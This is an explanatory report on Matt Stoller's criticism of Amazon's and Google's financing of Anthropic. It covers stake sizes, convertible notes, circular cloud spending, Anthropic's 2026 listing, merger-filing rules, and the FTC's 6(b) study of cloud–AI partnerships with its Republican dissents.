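# Matt Stoller on Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic and the FTC's inquiry into AI partnerships

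## Who is Matt Stoller, and what do Amazon and Google own of Anthropic?

Matt Stoller is an American writer on monopoly and antitrust law, which restrains dominant companies and blocks some mergers. He has published the newsletter BIG since 2019 and is director of research at the American Economic Liberties Project, a Washington group that campaigns for stronger antitrust enforcement. Earlier he worked as a congressional aide, including in the House of Representatives after the 2008 financial crisis. He belongs to the antimonopoly movement, whose writers, lawyers and officials believe that concentrated corporate power harms democracy as well as raising prices.

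Stoller set out that view in *Goliath: The 100-Year War Between Monopoly Power and Democracy* (2019). Much of the story follows Wright Patman, a Texas congressman who tried to impeach the banker and Treasury secretary Andrew Mellon in 1932 and who lost the chair of the House Banking Committee in 1975, when younger Democrats voted him out. Stoller sees that vote as the point when the Democratic Party gave up its antimonopoly tradition. His central claim is that monopoly is a political danger as well as an economic one, because whoever controls a market that others depend on also governs them in part. He has since criticised how the largest technology companies finance the AI developers that depend on them.

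Anthropic, one of those developers, is a San Francisco company that builds large AI models and sells access to them under the name Claude. Seven former employees of its rival OpenAI founded it in 2021.

Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest outside backers, and both also rent it computing power through their cloud businesses. They resell Claude to their cloud customers for a fee and sell competing models, Amazon's Nova and Google's Gemini.

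### How the stakes grew

Most of the early money came as convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares at a later event, such as the next funding round. Until then, the lender has a claim on part of the company but is not yet a shareholder.

| Date | Investor | Amount | Form and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Google | About $300 million | A reported 10% of the company |
| September 2023 | Amazon | Up to $4 billion | Convertible notes; $1.25 billion at once, the rest by March 2024. Amazon became Anthropic's main cloud provider |
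| October 2023 | Google | Up to $2 billion | $500 million at once, the rest over time |
| November 2024 | Amazon | $4 billion | Convertible notes. Amazon became the main partner for training models |
| January 2025 | Google | $1 billion | Raised Google's total to about $3.3 billion |
| First half of 2026 | Amazon | Up to $25 billion | Part at once, part on milestones |
| April 2026 | Google | Up to $40 billion | $10 billion at once, at a valuation of $350 billion; $30 billion subject to performance targets |
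| November 2026 | Google | $10 billion, out of the $40 billion | Non-voting shares, at the price of the stock market listing |

The two 2026 commitments are maximums, and neither company has paid the full amount. Amazon had invested about $18 billion by the time of the listing, and Google had invested about $23 billion before its November purchase, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026), a Fortune article based on the final prospectus. Amazon may still owe up to $15 billion. Google's November purchase reduced its remaining commitment from $20 billion to $10 billion, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

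The conditions Anthropic must meet to receive the remainder are only partly public. The contracts it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in October link Google's later payments to revenue targets and Amazon's to units of computing capacity. However, Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found the targets and units blacked out, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the conditions are.

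Amazon's notes were the best bargain of the series. They convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the loan, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Anthropic's shares went on sale at $83. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors calculates in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026) that the notes still outstanding at the listing had a face value of $6.2 billion and could be converted into 1.84 billion shares, worth about $152.8 billion at that price.

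### What the two companies hold since the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. Anthropic (2026) put the proceeds at $93.5 billion, including the sale of extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy. Alongside the public sale, it sold $26 billion of non-voting shares privately, at the IPO price of $83 each, to seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. Most of the seven were its suppliers.

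Neither Amazon nor Google sold shares in the offering. Anthropic's seven founders sold all 23,648,646 of the shares that came from existing holders. Each founder sold 3,378,378, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026).

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Cash invested so far | About $18 billion | About $33 billion |
| Shares held | 1.94 billion | 1.77 billion |
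| Part of the company | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Value at $83 a share | About $161 billion | About $147 billion |
| Votes on ordinary matters | None | None |
| Anthropic's minimum spending with the investor | $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |

Other sources give different percentages. Before the listing, court documents put Google's stake at about 14%, under a contractual cap of 15%, and analysts guessed that Amazon's was in the mid to high teens. Reports from the days just before trading give 14.7% for Amazon and 13.7% for Google. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) makes clear that these figures come from a preliminary filing that assumed a price of $74. The final figures are now slightly high because they leave out the 147 million extra shares that the banks took up. With those shares included, Amazon owns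 about 14.5% and Google about 13.3%.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic would grow to 23.6% if all its notes converted into shares. Notes for 293 million shares converted at the listing. The notes for the other 1.55 billion did not, because Amazon's contract lets it convert only while its stake stays at or below 12%, and Amazon chose not to waive that limit.

Amazon can hold 14.6% despite a 12% limit, evidently because the two percentages are based on different share counts. Its 1.94 billion shares would be 12% of about 16.1 billion. That total lies between the 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the offering and the 18.1 billion that Cape Fear Advisors calculates by adding every share that options, notes and staff awards could still create. As the share count used for the limit grows, Amazon can convert more notes at the end of each quarter. It gets cash for any notes that have not converted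 by maturity.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the SEC before it sells shares to the public, describes who holds the votes. Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as the public's Class A stock but no vote except where the law requires one. A company owned by the founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board. If Amazon or Google sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally convert to Class A shares, which the buyer can vote.

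Any influence the two investors have must therefore come from their other roles, which are supplying computing power and bringing in customers. Between January and September 2026, the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft accounted for some 44% of Anthropic's sales, up from 11% in 2023. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warned investors that cloud providers may put their own computing needs first and may learn things about its operations that help their competing products. These warnings come from a risk section, so they describe what could happen and aren't evidence that it has. But they do indicate that Anthropic's dependence lies in its contracts. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also looked at contracts when it examined such partnerships.

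### Why the deals needed no merger filing

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 usually requires a company to notify the FTC and the Justice Department, and then wait, before buying another company's voting shares above a certain value. That threshold was about $111 million in 2023. Amazon's first commitment to Anthropic was about 36 times that amount.

The rule depends on voting rights, though, and a convertible note has none, so an investor can lend billions of dollars through one without a filing. The duty to notify arises only if the note is about to convert into voting shares. If it converts into non-voting shares, as Amazon's did at the listing, the conversion need not require a filing either. An investor can therefore come to own a seventh of a company without making the filing that would normally alert the authorities.

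A merger usually means that one company takes over another, and many merger regimes, including the European Union's, review only deals that give the buyer control or something close to it. Amazon and Google each hold a minority stake in Anthropic, meaning less than half of the company, and their shares carry no votes. US law can require a filing even for a minority stake, such as a purchase of 15% of a company's voting shares. These deals stayed out of the US system more because the shares carry no votes than because the stakes are small.

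The authorities could have challenged the stakes at any time, even without a filing. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger statute, covers the purchase of any part of another company's stock where the effect may be to lessen competition substantially, whether or not anyone had to report it. But without a filing, the authorities got no automatic notice or waiting period, so they had to ask for information about the deals.

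### How circular spending works

Critics call the combination of cloud contracts and shares circular spending, because an investor's money returns to it as payment for its own products. The following example uses invented companies and round numbers.

Suppose a cloud provider pays $10 billion for new shares that give it 10% of an AI developer, valuing the developer at $100 billion. Over the next year, the developer spends $8 billion of that money renting the provider's computers. The provider records the $8 billion as revenue. Supplying the service costs it $5 billion, so its operating profit is $3 billion.

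Then outside investors buy new shares in the developer at three times the earlier price. The provider does nothing, but its $10 billion stake is now worth $30 billion, and it records a $20 billion gain.

For the year, the provider reports $23 billion of profit before tax: $3 billion from renting out computers and $20 billion from the revaluation. Its cash fell by $7 billion, because it spent $10 billion on the shares and $5 billion on running costs and got $8 billion back. Nothing in these accounts is false, since the developer did use the computers and the outsiders did pay the higher price. But the provider's own investment paid for the revenue, and most of the profit is an estimate that a later funding round could reverse.

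Amazon's results for the first quarter of 2026 show the last step on a large scale. Fortune (2026) reported a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion from Anthropic, $12.3 billion of it from revaluation. The gain followed a funding round in February and the conversion of some of Amazon's notes into preferred stock, neither of which gave Amazon any cash. Over the first nine months of the year, Amazon's gains on private investments, mostly Anthropic, reached $62.9 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its private stake.

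Amazon's reported earnings understate how far its whole position has risen, because it books changes in the value of its unconverted notes outside profit. The gains are also on paper, which is easier to see now that Anthropic has a public share price. Anthropic's stock first traded at $111.50 and closed at $81.91 on 24 November. That drop cut the value of Amazon's Anthropic shares by about $57 billion, more than three times the total Amazon has paid in.

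The real figures differ from the illustration in that the investments would cover only a fraction of Anthropic's promised spending. Amazon has invested $18 billion, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, so the investment would cover about a sixth of the bill even if all of it went back to Amazon. For Google the proportion is about 27%. Most of the money has to come from Claude's customers or from other investors. Novaknown gives Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter as about $17 billion, so customers are already a substantial source. Anthropic's arrangement with the chip company Broadcom is more circular. Rijo reports that Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, at 9% interest, in place of rent for equipment, and that no cash changes hands when Anthropic draws on them.

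Anthropic also owes Amazon and Google minimum sums "regardless of actual usage", according to its prospectus. If demand for Claude fell short, the two companies' shares in Anthropic would be worth less, but Anthropic would still owe them the same minimum payments.

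## What has Stoller said about Big Tech's financing of AI developers?

Stoller has commented on AI finance only briefly, mostly in texts about other subjects. His most direct comment, from February 2026, concerns Amazon's investment in OpenAI. No known comment of his assesses Amazon's or Google's stakes in Anthropic.

### Statements from 2023 to 2026

In December 2023, three months after Amazon's first commitment to Anthropic, Stoller gave an email interview to a POLITICO technology newsletter. In Robertson's *5 questions for Matt Stoller* (2023), he argued that AI is a business method, not a product. He compared it to the wheel, which has no regulator of its own, and wanted policymakers to study the specific markets where companies use AI. For large language models, which Anthropic and OpenAI build, that meant looking at "Nvidia's market power or cloud computing competition". Nvidia makes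 most of the chips that train these models.

Stoller did not discuss investments in AI developers in that interview. He cited OpenAI as a success for small companies because it brought to market a technology that Google had invented but not deployed. Microsoft had already committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, which makes it an awkward example given the later criticism of such deals.

In February 2026, when OpenAI raised $110 billion, including $50 billion from Amazon, Stoller wrote in BIG that the deal added to a "thicket of circular financing". His comment was about OpenAI, but the deal's terms resemble Anthropic's. Newcomer, a newsletter about startups, reported that Amazon would pay $15 billion immediately and $35 billion when OpenAI met performance targets. OpenAI would spend $100 billion over eight years with Amazon's cloud business and use more of Amazon's own Trainium chips.

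The complaint was already common outside the antimonopoly movement. Two months earlier, when the investment under discussion was $10 billion, Charles Fitzgerald, who writes about the cloud industry, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's cloud contract with Amazon was "a fake deal." He argued that OpenAI could not afford what it had promised to buy and that Amazon's investment would help cover the gap.

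Stoller (2026) accused AI executives of engineering a panic about human extinction in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, a BIG essay published on 11 September. It appeared two days after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Stoller pointed out that Anthropic's stock market listing would make millionaires and billionaires of the people raising the alarm. He also doubted that Anthropic and its rivals had a sustainable business, since they had raised hundreds of billions of dollars, were probably unprofitable, and faced fierce competition from each other and from cheaper Chinese models.

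The doubt about profits had some basis. When Anthropic published its accounts in October, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) described the losses as giant. Stoller's forecast of the listing was less accurate. He expected Anthropic to list within six weeks at a value of several trillion dollars, but the listing took ten weeks and the offer price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion.

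Stoller's harshest language is in *AI is an elite crime spree*, a BIG post that the blogger Belshaw (2026) quoted at length in *Big Tech & AI* on 19 September. There Stoller calls the hyperscalers (the largest cloud providers) "illegal monopolists" and refers to "financial chicanery" in the funding of data centres. Both phrases come from a list of wrongs that Stoller mentions before turning to the post's main subject, OpenAI's use of copyrighted news articles.

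In the same list, Stoller calls Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud, Anthropic's most important initial funder. The list does not name Amazon or Google as funders of the company. Bankman-Fried's businesses put about $500 million into Anthropic in 2022, more than anyone else had by then, although the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had led an earlier round. The bankruptcy estate sold those shares in 2024, so they have no bearing on who has influence over Anthropic now.

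Three days after Belshaw's post, Stoller and the journalist David Dayen released an episode of their podcast, *Organized Money*, about AI companies' sudden interest in federal regulation. In the episode notes, they attribute that interest to a fear of legal liability, citing Colorado, where technology companies lobbied to replace a state AI law (Dayen and Stoller, 2026). They do not discuss AI companies' financing in the notes.

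### The argument behind the remarks

Together with *Goliath*, these remarks suggest an argument about investments in AI developers, but readers have to infer two of its four steps.

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A few companies control the computing power that AI developers need | Stoller, in 2023 and again in September 2026 |
| Developers have to take those companies' money to get it | Inferred |
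| The money comes back to the investors as revenue | Stoller, about OpenAI, in February 2026 |
| So the investors gain influence over possible rivals without buying them | Inferred from the claim in *Goliath* that whoever controls a market governs those who depend on it |

The conclusion about control does not depend on the claim about circular spending, because an AI developer that raised all its money from pension funds would still rely on whoever rented it computers. The worry about circular spending is that trouble at one company would spread quickly to the others. Stoller's "thicket" remark is about these financial ties, so it supports a warning about a bubble better than a warning about control.

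Circular spending may give the developer some power over the investor. Amazon has booked such large gains on Anthropic that putting heavy pressure on the startup would hurt Amazon's own accounts.

Stoller's claim about who controls computing power is the best supported of the four, but "illegal monopolists" goes further than the courts have. US judges have found that Google illegally monopolised internet search and parts of online advertising. None has found that Amazon, Google or Microsoft holds an illegal monopoly in cloud computing, where the three compete.

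### What Stoller would do about it

In the 2023 interview, Stoller proposed that no company be allowed a stock market value above $100 billion. He also favoured breaking up big companies, for example by separating YouTube from Google. He argued that big companies hold back innovation because they deploy only technology that does not disrupt their existing business, and their engineers spend their time in meetings and asking for permission.

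The cap would end the arrangement between Anthropic and its backers, because none of the three companies, Amazon, Google and Anthropic, could exist in its present form. Even Anthropic is about eleven times the size the cap allows. But separating YouTube from Google would not affect Google's stake in Anthropic or its cloud contract.

By September 2026 Stoller had shifted his emphasis to enforcing existing laws, including criminal law. He wrote that he would not oppose new rules or a new regulator but thought them beside the point, because a government that won't apply current rules to powerful companies won't apply new ones either. He directed this criticism at Attorney General Todd Blanche, who had just announced that the Justice Department would lean strongly against litigation over AI. Stoller therefore looked to private lawsuits and state enforcers.

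Those routes could be used to challenge the stakes in Anthropic, although Stoller did not apply them that way. The Clayton Act lets private parties and states, as well as federal authorities, sue over anticompetitive share purchases. A competing AI developer that could not get computing power on fair terms might bring such a case. It would have to prove that the investment itself threatened competition, not just complain about the size of Amazon or Google.

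### How dependent is Anthropic?

The inferred claim that developers must take cloud providers' money was nearly true in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that Google became Anthropic's "preferred cloud provider" with its first investment, and that within about nine months Amazon became the "primary cloud provider" with a larger offer. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, attributes such partnerships to the industry's belief that bigger models are better. Larger models need more computing power to train and to answer users, which leaves developers with few possible suppliers.

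The claim is weaker now because Anthropic's public offering alone raised nearly twice what Amazon and Google together have invested since 2023. Anthropic can raise money without its cloud providers, but it still needs their computers.

Its filing shows how large that need is. Hoffman and colleagues found $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. In *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, Scherer (2026) puts Anthropic's total spending commitments at nearly $900 billion, or about thirteen years of revenue at the latest quarter's rate. Most of these commitments run into the 2030s. Minimum payments to Amazon and Google, the two suppliers that own large stakes in Anthropic, make up only about a quarter of the total.

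Matthew Scherer is a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly group where Stoller once worked. He wanted the SEC to stop Anthropic's listing because circular deals and unclear accounts made it hard for investors to see the company's true position. He also objected that Anthropic's 2026 results had not been audited. That is normal for a company that lists partway through a year, since the SEC requires audits only of full years, but it matters more here because so much of Anthropic's growth happened in 2026. The listing went ahead seventeen days later.

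Scherer returned to the subject in *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026), a discussion published on 3 December by the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. The other participants were Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise and Brian Chen of the research group Data & Society. Suzanne Kahn, who introduced it, asked the three about the industry's circular structure and how a downturn would affect Americans, including those who own no AI shares. This takes up the financial half of Stoller's criticism, which is separate from whether Amazon and Google can steer Anthropic, because a crash could do great damage even if they had no influence over it.

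### Can Amazon and Google steer a company that competes with them?

Anthropic's history is the strongest evidence against the conclusion. The company rents computing power from three rivals, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and in 2023 it used Amazon's offer to avoid relying on Google alone. The technology news site The Information reported in 2024 that Anthropic was more independent of its investors than OpenAI was. Amazon and Google also have no votes in Anthropic, which is further evidence against the conclusion.

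Anthropic has also grown quickly while selling products that compete with those of Amazon and Google, so if its backers wanted to keep a rival small, they failed. According to the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026), a funding round before the listing valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and its revenue had by then reached a rate of $47 billion a year, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Evans adds that Anthropic counts its sales before paying the cloud companies that run its models for customers, whereas OpenAI counts what is left afterwards. This difference inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, but it doesn't explain a fivefold rise.

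One reply from Stoller's allies is that the cloud providers never needed to keep Anthropic small. The AI Now Institute argues that the quickest way to profit from AI is to sell computing power, so the cloud companies gain whichever developer wins. Using three clouds gives Anthropic some bargaining power with each provider but leaves it dependent on the same small group. The Information similarly describes Microsoft's and Amazon's investments in OpenAI as a way to get more cloud business. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, which has agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's services. On this account, the investors care more about sales than about controlling the developer's decisions.

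A former FTC litigation official goes further in the Financial Times' *AI poses a new antitrust problem*, arguing that hyperscalers' controlling stakes in AI companies ensure that the industry develops in ways that suit their infrastructure. The stakes in Anthropic are non-voting minority stakes, so they are not controlling. Influence over technical choices is more plausible, because Amazon became Anthropic's main partner for training models as part of an investment, and a developer that adapts its software to one company's chips will find it expensive to switch.

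Another reply concerns what happens if the boom ends. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, compares AI to the railroads and warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a crash could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. This is a reasonable concern because Anthropic would still owe fixed payments if its revenue fell, and Amazon and Google would be among the few companies rich enough to rescue it. But this is a forecast, and Anthropic's present success isn't evidence for or against it.

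Amazon's stake in Anthropic could also weaken competition without giving Amazon any influence over the company. In *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000), Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop distinguished an investor's financial interest in a rival from its control over that rival. A financial interest alone can reduce the investor's own incentive to compete. Suppose a customer who would bring either company $100 in profit leaves Amazon's Nova for Claude. Amazon loses $100, but its 14.6% share of Anthropic's gain is worth $14.60, and it earns more if Claude runs on its computers. Amazon therefore has somewhat less reason to compete for that customer. The effect is modest at this level of ownership. Stoller does not make this argument, but it fits non-voting shares better than a theory of control does.

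### The legal dispute

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, concluded in March 2026 that there was little basis for antitrust intervention in generative AI. Stoller's September essay offers some support for this view, because it describes fierce competition between developers, price cuts at OpenAI and cheap Chinese alternatives, the opposite of what a monopoly usually produces. No reply from Stoller to Barnett was found.

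Stoller's 2023 interview implies that Barnett is looking at the wrong market. Developers can compete fiercely to sell models while all of them buy chips and computing power from a few suppliers. The competition may even help those suppliers, because each developer has to buy more computing power to keep up.

Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, law professors at Berkeley and Vanderbilt, worked out this position in legal detail in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The argument is theirs, not Stoller's. They divide the industry into layers, from chips at the bottom through cloud computing and models to applications at the top. The lower layers are concentrated because they are very expensive to enter and large suppliers have lower costs. A company that operates in several layers can use its strength in one to favour its own products in another.

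Narechania and Sitaraman draw their remedies largely from US laws developed for railroads, telephone networks and other utilities. Structural separation would bar a company from owning businesses in certain neighbouring layers. Nondiscrimination rules would make it serve all customers on equal terms. A public option would have the government offer computing power itself.

A separation rule could force Amazon to choose between running a cloud business and holding shares in a model developer such as Anthropic. A nondiscrimination rule would let Amazon keep the shares but require it to offer the same prices and access to developers it hasn't invested in. Neither rule would require proof that a particular investment had harmed competition, which Barnett finds lacking. But both would probably need new legislation, and Stoller expects little from new laws while the government declines to enforce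 existing ones.

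## What did the FTC ask, what did it find, and how did Stoller see it?

In 2024, the FTC used a research power to examine Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, without suing anyone. Its staff reported their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) but did not judge whether the deals were legal. Stoller welcomed both the inquiry and the report.

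### What a 6(b) study can do

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act allows the agency to order a company to answer written questions about its business, conduct and dealings with other companies, even if the agency doesn't suspect it of anything. In such an inquiry, known as a 6(b) study, the FTC can obtain contracts and internal documents that outsiders wouldn't normally see. But it can't use the study to impose a fine or stop an investment without bringing a case and proving that someone had broken the law.

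The agency may publish what it learns if that serves the public interest, but it must protect trade secrets. Staff therefore combine the companies' answers or remove their names, so many findings are hard to attribute to a particular company.

In 2020 the FTC began using the same method to examine a decade of acquisitions that five large technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, did not have to report. It counted 616, of which 94 were above the size at which the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act normally requires a filing. The study measured how many deals escaped routine review, as the investments in Anthropic later did, but the FTC did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

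### The orders of January 2024

On 25 January 2024 the FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The orders covered three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, Amazon's with Anthropic and Google's with Anthropic. Staff picked these because press reports suggested they were the largest of their kind. The Commission voted 3-0 to approve the orders, which gave the companies 45 days to respond.

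Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said the study would help show whether investments by dominant companies "risk distorting innovation and undermining fair competition."

The FTC asked for the contracts and the strategic reasons for them. It also asked how far each company influenced its partner's decisions, including those on product launches, prices and hiring. It demanded senior managers' analyses of how the deals would affect competition, and their documents since January 2022 on exclusivity, privileged access and the supply of computing power. The companies also had to hand over anything they had given other governments investigating the same subjects.

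Microsoft replied that partnerships between independent companies promote competition (Mathews, 2024, *The FTC's inquiry into Microsoft, Amazon, and Alphabet's AI alliances*). Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had argued at Davos that month that partnerships were one way to compete with companies that do everything themselves. Google hoped the study would expose cloud companies with a history of "locking-in customers", which sounds like a reference to Microsoft. Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

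Nadella had a point, because without partnerships the cloud providers might have built all their AI models in-house. Google had already bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, and few others could have financed Anthropic on this scale in 2023. But a partnership can keep a developer in business and still restrict it, so the terms of each deal matter.

### What the contracts contained

The companies supplied information until September 2024, and staff added public information up to January 2025. The FTC released the report on 17 January, three days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency.

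Each cloud provider held shares in its partner or rights to its profits, so it stood to gain if the partner grew. According to press reports, all three partnerships also involved revenue sharing, including a share of what developers earned by selling access to their models directly. Some of the companies thought a cloud provider might one day buy its partner outright, while others were less receptive to the idea.

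The cloud providers' rights over their partners varied. In at least one partnership, the cloud provider's executives could advise the developer, and in at least one, the developer had to give advance notice of important decisions. At least one developer could not release a new model on its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud, or offer a substantially better version on its own service. This made it harder for the developer to win customers directly, without paying the cloud provider for introducing them.

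The developers also promised to spend a large part of their investors' money on those investors' clouds, which FTC staff called circular spending. Internal documents suggest that more than one company saw the investment and the cloud contract as linked, and one cloud provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. One provider had claimed publicly that the two were separate because different teams had handled them.

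One cloud provider also saw little risk in building computers for its partner. If the developer ran out of money, the provider could rent the machines to someone else or use them itself. This supports the claim, which Stoller later made about OpenAI, that the investors expected their money to come back as revenue.

The partners also shared technology and information. Developers received technical support, access to the cloud providers' business customers and discounted computing power. Some discounts were much larger than the advertised ones, but FTC staff could not tell how they compared with those that other large customers negotiated privately.

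In return, cloud providers learned about their partners' models, methods and finances. One saw weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. One document described a partnership as a "bridge" until the cloud provider's own model could compete. In at least one partnership, employees worked inside the other company, and one respondent called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology.

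### Which findings concern Anthropic?

Staff named companies mostly where the information was already public. Those passages show a clear difference between Anthropic's partnerships and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI.

| Subject | Anthropic with Amazon or Google | OpenAI with Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Non-voting shares | A right to profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion |
| Board | No seat reported | Microsoft had an observer until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for over three years |
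| Choice of cloud | Two providers, with Amazon as the primary one | Microsoft only |
| Promised cloud spending | At least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google | "Billions" |
| Hardware | Helps Amazon develop its Trainium chips | Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI |

The strongest examples of control, the board positions and the exclusive contract, therefore concern only Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft's exclusivity has since ended, as OpenAI's later cloud contract with Amazon shows. Anthropic is more notable for its spending promises. FTC staff put Google's investment at $2.55 billion, less than Anthropic had promised to spend with Google.

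Most of the other findings don't name the companies involved. The restriction on releasing models, the weekly revenue trends and the plan to train on a partner's output might involve Anthropic, OpenAI or both.

Staff left some findings anonymous, but two of the three partnerships were Anthropic's, so anything they found in "multiple" partnerships must apply to at least one of those two. Staff used that word for both cloud providers' access to core technology, such as models and training methods, and restrictions on developers' dealings with other cloud providers. Anthropic must therefore have agreed to some version of each with Amazon or Google. The restrictions evidently did not stop it from using both companies' clouds.

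### Three possible harms

Staff then described three ways in which the partnerships could weaken competition, which they called "areas to watch".

#### Access to computing power and engineers

A cloud provider that owns part of one developer may gain by limiting the computing power it rents to that developer's competitors. It would lose their fees, but its stake in the developer would rise in value if the developer took their customers. Exclusive contracts could also hurt other cloud providers, which need large customers to expand. If those providers stayed small, every developer would have fewer places to rent computers.

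The documents do show a shortage. In 2023 one cloud provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods. A cloud provider also complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding scarce chips and using a disproportionate share of them. But demand was rising everywhere, and none of the published passages shows a provider withholding computers to protect its investment.

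The evidence on engineers is weaker. Staff asked whether the partnerships might concentrate scarce specialists in a few companies, but their main examples came from other deals, in which Microsoft, Google and Amazon hired the heads of the startups Inflection, Character.ai and Adept.

#### The cost of switching

An AI developer that has promised to spend billions of dollars with one cloud provider has less to spend elsewhere. It also has a reason to stay if it wants more investment from that company. Switching is technically difficult too. Amazon and Google rent out their own AI chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that leaves must move its data and adapt its software to different chips. OpenAI appears to have still been moving its work to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after their partnership began.

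The result can be lock-in, where switching suppliers costs so much that a customer stays. Anthropic has avoided depending on a single cloud, but its promised spending with Amazon and Google has grown from at least $7 billion to about $231 billion, which makes leaving either much harder.

#### Sensitive information

All three cloud providers build AI models that may compete with those of their partners. A provider that knows which of its partner's products sell best, or how the partner trains its models, can use this knowledge to improve its own models. It can also see how often customers use each model in its marketplace, including models from developers in which it has no stake.

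This is the best documented of the three concerns, because the internal papers show that sensitive information reached cloud providers and that some providers wanted to learn from it. One provider noted that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it. A respondent mentioned the risk that cloud providers would clone their partners' research. But the contracts allowed much of this sharing, and staff did not establish that any developer had lost business as a result.

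Staff did not look for violations of the law in any of the three areas, and they found none. They wrote that the FTC would need evidence from companies outside the study to measure the partnerships' effect on competition. The report therefore does not show that the partnerships are illegal or that the FTC cleared them.

### The dissent

All five commissioners voted to let staff publish the report, but the two Republicans objected to the part about possible harms. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publication because the company documents added to what the public knew. He also wanted the FTC to make sure large technology companies did not control AI developers in order to weaken a competitive threat, a concern close to Stoller's.

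Ferguson objected that the study could not support broad conclusions about the industry's future, or even about the partnerships themselves, because it had taken less than a year and covered only three partnerships among five companies. He advised readers to skip the section on harms or read it "with tremendous skepticism." He also feared that hasty regulation could stifle the technology or drive its development abroad.

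Melissa Holyoak joined Ferguson's statement and also wrote her own, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2025). She thought the report left "no doubt" that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had significant roles in shaping AI. She suggested that the FTC might next examine whether contracts between such companies restrict free speech, which the study had not covered.

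Ferguson was right that five companies' papers cannot show what happened to their competitors. His criticism best fits the section's idea that a cloud provider might deprive other developers of computing power, which was largely conjecture. It fits less well with the flow of sensitive information to cloud providers, which was not conjecture. Staff had also stated the limits he pointed out, so the dispute was mostly over whether the FTC should publish warnings before it can test them.

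### Did the study find nothing?

Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a think tank in Virginia, was harsher. In *FTC Investigates AI Collusion*, he wrote that the FTC had "found nothing" and compared Khan to a prosecutor whose indictment makes the front page while the later acquittal gets little notice. As evidence that competition was healthy, he cited heavy venture capital funding and Google's plan to reach 500 million users with its Gemini chatbot.

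The comparison with a trial doesn't work, because a 6(b) study has no defendant and cannot end in an acquittal. Steidler quoted the staff's statement that the report was not a formal legal or economic analysis, but the staff were describing the limits of their work, not judging the companies' conduct. The FTC also did not accuse anyone in its orders of collusion, which usually means a secret agreement between competitors.

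Judged by its purpose, the study did find something. It uncovered links between investments and cloud contracts that one company had publicly denied, restrictions on how developers could sell their models, and flows of confidential information to potential competitors. The signs of competition Steidler cites concern the sale of AI models, so they don't show whether the supply of computing power is competitive. One of those signs is the growth of Google, which the FTC was studying.

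His criticism is stronger when applied to Khan's announcement. She had said the study would help show whether the investments risked undermining fair competition. A year later, staff had described several ways that could happen but had not worked out how likely any of them was.

### How Stoller saw it

Stoller commented on the day the FTC sent its orders, a month after the POLITICO interview in which he had left out such investments. In the American Economic Liberties Project's press release *FTC Hones in on Big Tech's Quasi-Mergers with AI Firms* (2024), he called the deals "quasi-mergers". He argued that large technology companies knew they could not buy the leading AI companies and were "exerting influence without formally calling it an acquisition."

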